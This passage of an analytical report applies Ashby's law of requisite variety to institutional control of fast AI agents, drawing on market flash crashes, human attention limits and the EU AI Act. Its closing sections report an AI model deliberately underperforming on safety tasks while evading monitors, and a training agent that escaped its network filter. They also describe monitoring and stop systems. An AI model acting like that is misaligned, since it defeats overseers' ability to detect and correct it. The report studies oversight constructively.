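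Interactions between agents are a better reason to worry. If the agents are independent, the same four rules work for all of them, as three rules did for the water bath over a year. But if one agent's behaviour changes the right response to another's, the rules have to cover combinations, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. Telukunta and colleagues argue that automated deployment worsens this problem, because the faster a company can launch agents, the sooner their interactions exceed what its supervisors can handle.

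They don't put real figures into either formula, and they admit that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate. Their evidence is a classification of 62 documented failures of AI agents. They judged that well-designed controls on a single agent would have prevented 52 of these, and attributed only two primarily to human oversight. But they assigned each failure to the earliest safeguard that could have stopped it, and they found that weak oversight played some part in 69% of the cases. Even so, narrower permissions for each agent would often have helped without faster supervision.

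### Whether machine behaviour needs a separate response

AI can clearly add to the variety that institutions face. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, where fake evidence has become easy to produce but is still hard to check. They connect this with Brandolini's law, an informal rule that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much effort as producing it. If a forger needs 10 minutes for each exhibit and a checker needs 100, one forger can keep ten checkers busy.

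But an institution doesn't have to respond to everything machines do. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), which applies Ashby's law to urban water systems, notes that "not all variety in the environment is equally important". Two institutions with different ranges of responses can both be effective if their environment is simple enough. Chin and colleagues use the example of a shepherd who controls a flock without directing each sheep.

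Suppose the AI agents in some industry take 100,000 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 needs a decision from a public office. The office can make 500 decisions a day. The agents' activity doubles every year, while the office's capacity grows by 20% a year.

| Year | Actions a day | Decisions needed, constant share | Decisions needed, share halves yearly | Office's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
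| 0 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 400 | 100 | 720 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 800 | 100 | 864 |
| 4 | 1,600,000 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,037 |

If the share stays constant, the office falls behind in year 4, even though it started with five times the capacity it needed. If the share halves every year, perhaps because the agents make fewer mistakes, the office's workload never changes. The argument therefore needs evidence that the number of cases that need a decision is growing faster than capacity, not just that machine activity is growing.

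Some responses also work whatever the machines are doing. Switching off a fleet of agents takes one decision, whether the fleet has ten possible states or 10^601. In Ashby's game, the "off" column would have the same letter in every row. This helps only if "off" is an acceptable outcome, which it may not be if the agents run a power grid. An institution that comes to depend on a system can lose this option even though the switch still works.

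In online debates about AI safety, some people have claimed that Ashby's law limits human control over any system more capable than people. This follows from Ashby's game only if the AI is the disturbance, people are the regulator and greater capability means greater variety.

The last of these assumptions, that a more capable system has more variety, is wrong in general. In any chess position, a strong program has the same legal moves as a beginner, and it wins by choosing better ones. A machine that pressed keys at random would have enormous variety but hardly any capability. A more capable opponent may still be harder to regulate, because it can look for situations in which the regulator has no good response, but that argument is about strategy and doesn't follow from the law of requisite variety.

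A more careful version of the claim replaces the opponent with an AI that is honest, wants people to stay in control and asks them about every decision it is unsure of. People can answer only so fast, so as the system grows, it could ask more questions than they can answer. This would not happen if the number of important decisions stayed roughly constant, or if people could describe what they want once, in enough detail for the AI to work out the rest. The water bath's designer did this with 4.75 bits. Nobody knows how long the description would have to be for a very capable AI, or whether people would keep revising it forever.

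### Whether institutions' capacity grows more slowly

One person's attention is roughly fixed, as Telukunta and colleagues assume, but an institution can hire more people, divide up the work and replace individual decisions with standing rules. Its procedures are harder to speed up because many protect people. For example, a court could decide faster if it heard only one side. Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations may even be an advantage when they set goals for humanity, because it leaves time to check whether the goals are good.

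Adding a person to the process doesn't always add capacity. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a related danger that people trust automated decisions too much and give up their own judgement while still appearing to supervise. A reviewer who can approve or refuse nominally has 1 bit of variety, but has none in practice if they always approve.

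The use of AI can also change an institution's capacity in either direction. Chin and colleagues give examples at three scales.

As evidence about individuals, they cite an experiment in which people worked on fractions with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. People can also gain variety from AI, for example when it lets non-programmers write programs.

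One example involving groups is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff, and Klarna cut back on hiring. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company began to hire people again. The number of conversations had been a poor measure of how many kinds of problem the assistant could solve.

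One concern for humanity as a whole is that institutions are becoming too alike. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88% of the market for business access to large language models. If a thousand agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time.

These examples make it plausible that an institution can lose capacity while it seems to be gaining it. But Chin and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how fast capacity grows compared with disturbances. Klarna also noticed and corrected its mistake, which is the kind of recovery Chin and colleagues think matters most.

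### Licences, bans, standards and liability

The premise that nothing else closes the gap is the weakest of the four. An institution can use its own machines to help it regulate. A legislature, unlike a thermostat, can also forbid some of the disturbances, which in Beer's terms is attenuation.

Chin and colleagues cite the ban on CFCs, chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, as an example of successful human control. The ozone layer has been gradually recovering. Governments didn't need a separate response to each product that contained CFCs.

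Licensing can slow disturbances to a pace that the regulator can handle. Suppose an agency has 20 examiners, each of whom can assess 12 AI systems a year, and companies develop 1,000 new systems a year. The agency can assess 240. Licensing doesn't increase that capacity, but it makes the other 760 systems wait instead of going into use unexamined. However, many harmless and useful systems then stay off the market, and the queue gets longer every year. The agency could exempt low-risk systems, but it would then need a quick and reliable way to recognise them.

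Standard interfaces reduce what a regulator has to know. If 30 companies each have their own procedure for halting an agent, an official in an emergency has to find the right one. If the law requires a single stop command, the official needs to know only that command, but anyone who learns to block it can block it at all 30 companies.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so the state doesn't have to foresee every kind of harm. In effect, each company becomes a regulator of its own systems, which it probably understands better than any official does. But payment comes after the harm, and the threat of liability does little to deter a company that couldn't afford to pay. Liability also has to fall on somebody who can prevent the failure, rather than on a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a system they can't control.

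A law could also limit how fast machines act. *Human-controllable AI* considers reducing the speed or scope of AI systems' decisions to match what people can supervise, and acknowledges that this would make the systems less valuable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a method that causes less delay, in which software traces how an agent's planned actions depend on one another. If an action needs human approval, the software holds that action and everything that depends on it, and lets the rest continue. For example, if one of an agent's ten planned actions is a payment that needs approval and two others depend on it, the agent can carry out the remaining seven while it waits. Companies then have less reason to cut back on oversight to keep their agents running.

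Attenuation sometimes moves variety elsewhere without reducing it. AI has made it easy to mass-produce poor scientific papers, and arXiv, an online archive of research, could no longer moderate them all. It now considers survey and position papers in computer science only if they have passed peer review at a journal or conference. This protects the archive but leaves the sorting to journals and conferences, which also receive machine-written papers.

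Enforcing a rule also takes variety. A ban replaces many questions about a product with one, whether somebody has broken the ban, but the regulator still has to be able to answer it. Violations are easier to detect for a chemical that needs a factory than for software that fits on a laptop. People also adapt to rules. A company that would need a licence for a large AI system might instead build several small ones and connect them.

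With software, a regulator's task also depends heavily on timing. A regulator can keep a system off the market with one refusal before its release, but to withdraw it after thousands of people have downloaded it, the regulator has to find every copy.

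## Evidence from markets, human supervisors and lawmaking

Much of the best evidence on whether fast machines can be controlled comes from stock and futures markets. These markets let software act faster than people long before most other institutions did. Exchanges also record every trade, so researchers can reconstruct a failure almost to the millisecond, which they cannot do for a government ministry.

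### Price spikes that end before anyone sees them

In 2010, the data company Nanex found that the price of a single share sometimes jumped or collapsed almost instantly. It called these events mini flash crashes, and counted any unbroken move of at least 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, including Nanex's founder, found 18,520 of them between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day. Most were over before a person could have intervened.

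This supports the premise that automated systems make disturbances more frequent, but gives less support to the idea that they make them more varied. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson blames the disturbances on trading programs that adopt the same behaviour and form "cyber mobs", which attack one part of the market. If he is right, a regulator faces only one kind of event, although a very fast one.

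Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, doubt that trading algorithms reacting to one another cause most mini flash crashes. In at least 60% of the events they studied, a single order to trade immediately at the available prices caused the largest part of the price change. Such large orders were more common during the financial crisis, and so were mini flash crashes. A quarter of the prices had almost recovered after one trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades.

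The market therefore absorbs part of these disturbances without a regulator acting. Whether the rest count as failures depends on the essential variable. If the aim is for share prices to be roughly right at the end of the day, a regulator may be able to ignore most mini flash crashes, but if nobody should ever trade at a freak price, there were thousands of failures.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

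The most famous failure was much larger and centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts and prices were falling rapidly.

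Normally, firms that buy and sell within the day absorb an imbalance like this by holding contracts for a short time. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account in this market for that day and the three days before. The combined holdings of these firms never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so the sale was more than 12 times their largest combined holdings. The fastest of these firms, the high-frequency traders, responded to prices in the same way during the crash as on the previous days. An unusually large disturbance was therefore enough to exhaust the firms' capacity to absorb it, without the machines doing anything new.

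By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Many traders had left stop orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each such sale could push the price down and trigger more, so the error was growing on its own. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the last six points of the fall took 5 milliseconds, so a supervisor with a reaction time of one second would have been 200 times too slow.

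The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds. It was programmed to stop matching buyers with sellers if a cascade of stop orders was about to push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the halt. The software then held an auction to find a restarting price, as it did every morning. Trading resumed at 1056.75 and the price rose to 1097 within three minutes. By 3:08 it was close to its level before the crash.

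A rule that can only halt trading or let it continue has 1 bit of variety, and this one required no information about who was selling or why. It suited the problem because a cascade can't continue without trades, whatever started it. The buyers came from the market, and the halt gave them five seconds to place their orders. People had done the slow work of choosing the six points and the five seconds in advance.

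Prices might have turned around even without the halt. The timing makes this seem unlikely, but it is only one case. The halt also covered only one contract, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors.

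So one crude automatic response can regulate a very fast system if the goal is narrow enough. This counts against the premise that nothing else can close the gap between fast machines and slow institutions. But it doesn't show that equally simple rules would work for broader goals, such as keeping a whole stock market orderly.

### Do trading pauses calm a market?

American regulators soon tried one of those broader goals. From June 2010, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. In April 2013, they began phasing in a new trigger, a price more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes.

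Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared all 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange up to June 2014 with similar price swings from before the pause rule existed. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped traders find a new price. Some traders placed orders against the trend before the pause began, probably because they knew the rule would protect them. But prices became more volatile before the pause and for up to thirty minutes afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

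Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found nearly the opposite in Tokyo. They studied the 500 most valuable listed companies from 2014 to 2021, mainly at the morning opening, when about 9% of shares had a pause. Simply comparing shares with and without pauses would be misleading, because the news that triggers a pause also makes prices volatile. They therefore made use of the fact that Tokyo sets its limits in yen instead of percentages. If the limit is 30 yen, a 1,000-yen share has to move 3% to trigger a pause, but a 1,500-yen share has to move only 2%. Similar shares therefore have different chances of a pause for reasons unrelated to the news.

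In the simple comparison, pauses were associated with higher volatility. After correcting for the news, Kasahara and Yamada found that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31%. The reduction was still roughly 10% when they started measuring 90 minutes later. During the pause, traders placed orders against the price movement, and about 14% of the movement had reversed by the time trading began. The effect was smaller when a regulator would most want it to work, which is for volatile shares that have recently fallen, particularly when the whole market is falling.

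Kasahara and Yamada argue that Hautsch and Horvath's comparison across years could reflect other changes in the market, such as the spread of high-frequency trading. Their own method seems better for measuring the effect of a single pause. However, the Tokyo rule was in force throughout their sample, so they couldn't compare markets with and without it. Both results may be right, since the two rules also differ. A Tokyo pause can end as soon as the orders balance, and half last three minutes or less, while an American pause always lasts five.

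A rule that halts trading can itself create a disturbance, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* reports that price falls in Chinese index futures became more likely as a market-wide halt approached. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* reports no magnet effect, and finds that price limits can reduce short-lived volatility and help markets recover after crashes.

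### Ten bits a second

Unlike an automatic halt, most forms of oversight require someone to understand what is happening. The premise that institutions' capacity grows slowly rests partly on the limits of human attention. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion.

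Their main example is a skilled typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes 10 bits a second. Meister explained the same rate differently in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is equivalent to about 10 bits.

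Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

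One objection is that the highest figure in the table is ten times the lowest. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit estimate contested and settles on "tens of bits per second". Differences in method probably explain part of the spread. Listening and speaking must keep the same pace in a conversation, yet their figures differ by a factor of three, most likely because researchers estimated the predictability of language differently.

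The measure also leaves a lot out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only choices that change the result of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. This omission matters more for brain research than for supervision, because muscle control doesn't help a supervisor judge a loan application.

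In 1956, Ashby assumed that a general dictates orders at 500 bits a minute, or 8.3 bits a second. At almost the same rate, 10 bits a second, a supervisor could produce 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day. By the data-rate theorem, 10 bits a second would in principle be enough to stabilise an error that grew almost 1,000-fold every second, but a person would react too late.

In practice, reading would probably limit a supervisor more than deciding would. Suppose an AI agent sends a 1,000-word report with each request for approval. The report contains about 5,000 characters, or 5,000 bits, and takes two to three minutes to read at 28 to 45 bits a second. A supervisor who did nothing else all day could read between 160 and 260 reports, and would send back only 1 bit for each, an approval or a refusal.

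This supports the premise about capacity for one person, but an institution can hire more readers or ask for shorter reports. A 100-word summary would raise the limit tenfold, as long as it contained everything the supervisor needed to know.

### People who check automated advice

A supervisor with plenty of time may still accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised crossover trial by Wang and other researchers, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

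The figure may be less bad than it sounds, because it is a share of the errors and not an error rate. Suppose clinicians misread 20 scans in 100 when working alone and 11 with AI help, five of them through automation bias. That share is about 45%, and the patients are clearly better off. If the clinicians had misread only 8 scans alone, the share would be the same but the AI would have made things worse. The percentage alone doesn't show whether a hospital should use the system.

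The trial shows that a human check is less useful than it appears, because the check adds no information when a clinician follows mistaken advice against the evidence of the scan. But this was one trial with 40 people, and a knee scan doesn't change while a clinician looks at it, so the result is only indirect evidence about supervising a fast fleet of AI agents.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that the people overseeing a good system gradually lose the ability to override it because they rarely need to. His evidence is thin. His argument fits the experiment on fractions, in which people who lost an AI assistant solved fewer problems than people who had never had one, but that experiment tested arithmetic rather than supervision.

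Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Bauer points out that a regulator can easily verify only the procedure, such as whether the company appointed and trained somebody. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

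Much also depends on what happens if the supervisor does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the supervisor to a gate if the system needs their approval, and to a switch if they can only step in to stop or change its output. A gate limits the machine to the supervisor's speed, so a slow supervisor causes a queue. With a switch, the machine keeps its own speed, and mistakes get through whenever the supervisor is slow or distracted. Reviewing the machine's actions later, for instance from a daily log, can improve its future behaviour but comes too late to prevent the mistakes in the log.

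### The AI Act and the pace of new models

Laws take much longer than supervisors. The main dates of the AI Act, with the postponements as Bauer reports them, are:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay parts of it |
| 27 July 2026 | The delay becomes law |
| 2 December 2026 | Postponed date for the transparency duties |
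| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices |

By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the proposal, and AI companies release new models far more often than that.

A new AI model isn't necessarily a new disturbance in Ashby's sense, because several models may call for the same response. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes how the EU AI Act defines AI systems by what they do, partly so that lawmakers wouldn't have to rewrite the definition as designs changed. The Act doesn't define "agent", but it still covers agents. It also places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and these duties apply to every new model above that threshold without another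 vote.

A fixed threshold can go out of date. The number of operations is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and better methods might produce a dangerous model with fewer operations. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but someone has to notice each one and make the case for designating it.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. When the Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees. At 10 bits a second, 140 people could produce about 40 million bits in a working day, four times the information in the enemy manoeuvres that overwhelmed Ashby's general. This comparison is almost useless, because nobody knows how many distinct problems the staff face or how many of those call for action. The staff count also leaves out the national authorities that enforce much of the Act. Budgets are even less informative, since the same money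 could pay for a hundred routine inspections or one very good test that every developer has to run.

Slow rules can also govern fast systems. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too quickly for the driver to correct it. The driver can still adjust the braking distance beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law. They suggest that this kind of control could remain workable for AI agents even where live supervision isn't. The five-second halt in the E-mini market worked the same way. Both depend on whether people can revise the limits before they go out of date.

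Institutions differ widely on that measure. The SEC approved its first trading pauses on 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash. The EU took 250 days to pass a change that mostly moved deadlines. The comparison is unfair to the EU, because the SEC was adding one narrow rule to a market that already ran on software and had its own halts. But it shows that an agency with a precise target and existing powers can move quickly.

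The stronger evidence that the EU is behind is its unfinished work. Companies were to rely on technical standards for the details of compliance, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that in early 2026 only one of the seven main standards had completed its public consultation. The AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Security researchers had by then classified the main attacks on agents, but too late for the drafters of the cybersecurity standard to use their findings. This fits the premise that problems grow faster than institutions' capacity to handle them, at least in this area and for now.

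The Act may keep some systems off the market altogether. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Like the trading halt, keeping a system off the market is a crude response that doesn't require the regulator to understand the system. But the duties for high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

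Other laws cover only part of that gap. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. Bauer expects that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, will settle whether the person supervising an AI system can really take over from it.

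## Machines that enlarge a regulator's capacity

Near the end of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby answers the worry that regulators will fall behind by arguing that people can build regulators with more capacity than their own. He imagines sociologists who want to regulate the social and economic world but have only human capacity. They could build a more capable regulator because a builder's capacity doesn't limit the capacity of what it builds. He even raises the possibility of a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with society's ills.

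Beer's amplifiers, such as ward managers who can borrow nurses, mostly add capacity by dividing decisions among people. Ashby's argument also covers machines, and he starts by measuring how much a designer contributes to one.

### Design as selection

Ashby treats design as choosing one machine from all those that someone might have built. To count the bits in that choice, he imagines the designer describing it over a telephone.

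In one of Ashby's exercises, a designer has to choose three electrical resistances, each from a list of seven standard values. That gives 343 possibilities, or 8.4 bits. If each resistance could be any whole number of ohms from 10 to 100, there would be 753,571 possibilities, or 19.5 bits.

The number of bits measures a choice, not the object chosen. A penny stamp printed as 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, takes about 49,800 bits to specify dot by dot. If the Queen picks the stamp from three designs, her choice amounts to 1.58 bits, because the artists have already made the rest of the selection.

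Several people can therefore share one selection. A man buying a car might decide that it must cost less than £1,000 and leave the rest to his wife, who might narrow the choice to two models and toss a coin. Ashby calls this supplementation. The contributions must still add up to the full selection required. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so if one person makes a 2-bit selection and another a 3-bit selection, somebody must supply at least 0.7 bits more.

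Selecting in stages can also be very fast. Ashby's extreme example is the search for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 he estimates are in the visible universe. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need a number of centuries too long for him to write out across the page. Someone who could find out each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would finish in just over four minutes, because 2^243 is about 10^73.

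A fast search requires a way to test many possibilities at once. Suppose a machine has 50 dials with 25 positions each, giving about 10^70 settings. If each dial controls a separate part, the designer can set them one at a time in at most 1,250 trials. If every dial affects every part, this shortcut may not exist. Ashby thought that most systems on earth divide into parts fairly well. An economy is harder to divide, because a change in interest rates affects jobs, rents and exports together.

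### A thermostat for a thousand bits

Suppose a water bath needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, which is one bit, so a year's corrections come to 36,500 bits. Ashby supposes that the owner could instead make a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection. Those 1,000 bits produce 36,500 bits of correct choices in a year, an amplification of about 36. The gain depends on repetition, because the thermostat takes ten days to make 1,000 bits of corrections. For a bath that needed correcting only once, making the thermostat would take more selection than it saved.

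The law of requisite variety still holds, because it compares a regulator with the disturbances that the regulator itself faces. The thermostat faces the draughts and cold flasks, and it can produce all 36,500 bits of responses. The owner only has to choose among possible machines. Information about each draught goes from the water to the thermostat without passing through the owner.

Ashby compares a machine that enlarges a regulator's capacity to a crane. A force of 1 lb on the lever may lift 1,000 lb without violating conservation of energy, because compressed air supplies the energy and the driver only directs it. A crane designer might deny that the crane amplifies anything, while someone who has to load a ship will say that it does. Ashby thinks both are right.

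Ashby's most useful example for institutions is a building with 2,000 rooms, where 20 men have to control the temperature and humidity. They may be unable to do this by hand but able to do it by maintaining an air conditioner in each room. Suppose each room needs 100 corrections a day and each man can make 480. Together the men can make 9,600 of the 200,000 corrections needed. If each air conditioner instead breaks down once in 100 days and takes two hours to repair, the men need only 40 of their 160 working hours a day for repairs. But if a power surge breaks all the air conditioners at once, the repairs will take 25 days.

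The extra selection can come from chance, too. In Ashby's homeostat, one part took new settings from a table of random numbers until the machine's needles settled at the centre, then kept those settings. Ashby didn't need to know the right settings in advance, because he had built in a test for them. He describes mammals similarly. Their genes specify a brain that can learn, and the environment supplies much of the detail the genes couldn't hold.

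The size of the amplification is easy to misread. In another of Ashby's examples, an owner protects apparatus from hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second by ordering the right one of three items in a catalogue. Choosing among three items takes 1.58 bits. If correcting each fluctuation takes 1 bit, the amplification ratio over a year is in the billions, but it mostly reflects the manufacturer's work.

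### What the maker still has to supply

Somebody has to decide what the machine is for. If a man requires only that a car be cheap and leaves the other choices to his wife, he gets a cheap car that otherwise suits her preferences. In the same way, whoever makes the choices that a machine's owner leaves open decides that part of the result. This hardly matters with a thermostat, because the owner can state the target in a few bits and the manufacturer has no reason to want a different temperature, but it could matter a great deal with a machine that regulates an economy.

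Similarly, the Queen can choose one of three designs for her stamp, but she can't get a fourth. An official who picks one of three plans written by software has 1.58 bits of control over the result, even if each plan is 500 pages long.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues treat alignment as a separate condition of control, alongside requisite variety. A subsystem's goals must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole, and overlapping subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with each other.

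The more responses a machine can give, the harder it is to align with what a regulator wants. Suppose an office uses software to handle 16 kinds of application. If the software can only approve or refuse, the office can specify its response to every kind with 16 bits. If it has eight responses, such as approval under various conditions, the office has to supply 48 bits or leave some of the choices to the software's developers. Each extra response makes the software more useful but also gives it another way to do something the office didn't want.

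The maker of a machine can give the machine a short goal instead of a long list of responses. But the shorter the instruction, the more the result depends on how the machine fills the gaps, and the more the maker needs to check it.

Checking a machine's decisions takes capacity too. Suppose a machine makes a million decisions a day and 100 of them are wrong. An inspector who reads 100 decisions a day at random will find an error about once in 100 days. If a second machine flags 200 suspicious decisions a day, including 90 of the wrong ones, two inspectors can read them all. But the other ten errors are among the 999,800 decisions that the second machine passed, and an inspector who reads 100 of those a day at random will find an error only about once in 1,000 days.

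Telukunta and colleagues propose adjusting agents' freedom to their record. A company sets a budget for bad decisions, and the agents need more human approval as they use it up. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams set a budget for the time a service may be down. The rule is sensible, but a bad decision is much harder to detect than a crashed website. Errors that nobody catches don't count against the budget, so a poorly monitored agent would keep its freedom longer than a well-monitored one that makes the same errors.

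### Who regulates the regulator

The machine that flags suspicious decisions also needs checking, and so does whatever checks it. Ashby met this regress when he concluded that only a regulator can deliberately make another regulator. He traced the first regulators to natural selection, which has favoured good regulators throughout the history of life.

Natural selection ends the regress for animals, because the ones that regulate badly die out. A government can rely on selection less, because it takes many trials and failures, and a country that hands its economy to a faulty regulator may not get a second trial.

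A more practical reply is that the work can shrink at each level. In Ashby's building, 2,000 conditioners need only 20 mechanics, and one doctor can look after the mechanics. Ashby remarks that the doctor might claim to be a third-level regulator of the rooms. The chain can stop once the remaining work is small enough for people to do. The weakness is that the doctor checks only the mechanics' health, and a healthy mechanic can still do bad repairs.

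The people in the rooms can make up for this. They will notice the cold whether the conditioner, the mechanic or the doctor is at fault, and they don't need to understand any of the three. This seems the best reply to the regress, since the regress then ends with the people the regulator is supposed to serve. However, they must notice the harm in time and have some way to make the regulator respond. Few people could tell, for example, that a bank's software had wrongly refused them a loan.

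Regulators can also check one another, as branches of government do. As with Ostrom's separate coastal authorities, this helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Two monitors that run on the same AI model may well miss the same faults.

### Software that supervises

Some regulators already use machines in this way. Since 2013, the SEC has used a system called MIDAS to collect about a billion records a day from the exchanges. Looking at each record for one second would take about 35,000 people working eight hours a day. MIDAS lets the SEC see far more and helps its analysts reconstruct events, but it doesn't give the agency any new way to intervene.

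A government could also license private companies to build the second regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of the licensed regulators. With 1,000 AI companies and ten private regulators, the government would have to check ten organisations.

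The private regulators' customers would be the companies they regulate, and some companies would prefer a lenient regulator. The government would have difficulty detecting leniency from results if accidents are rare. If a strict regulator's clients had a serious accident once every 20 years on average, and a lenient one's had one every five years, about 90% of strict regulators and 67% of lenient ones would have a clean record after two years. The government would therefore need to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, which would use up some of the capacity it had saved.

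AI companies have gone furthest in using machines to supervise machines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI that works in stages much like Ashby's. Simple classifiers inspect every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to staff, who are expected to pause the affected work.

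In July 2026, OpenAI reported that new monitoring had caught considerably more misbehaviour in a replay of a small set of past cases, and had missed only low-severity incidents. The company already knew about these cases, so the test gives little evidence of whether the monitoring would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed deliberately weak work by one of its models.

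An institution can also detect a problem long before it stops it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how, on 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its isolated computing environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

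OpenAI has since announced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026), the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains the steps:

1. A monitor sends the identity of the job to the control system, which marks it as stopped.
2. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
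3. If the job is on the stopped list, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If the control system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system works again. This is a good design for a crude response. Like a trading pause, it requires no understanding of what the job was doing, and a fault leads to a halt instead of a loss of control.

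If someone had decided to stop the September run as soon as the staff member acknowledged the alert, a 35-second stop would have ended it less than 16 minutes after the first successful question. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the run. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's target for raising an alert is 30 minutes from the first sign of a concern, about 50 times longer than the stop. Speeding up the stop, as OpenAI intends to, will therefore do little to end a run sooner unless detection and decision also get faster.

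The system covers OpenAI's most advanced research, while its public services have separate emergency procedures. Large public models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and Stan reports that some experts doubt a single switch could stop them. American politicians also disagree about who should control such a switch. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave the decision to the companies. The secretary's power would add to the government's possible responses, but the government would still need to know when to use it.

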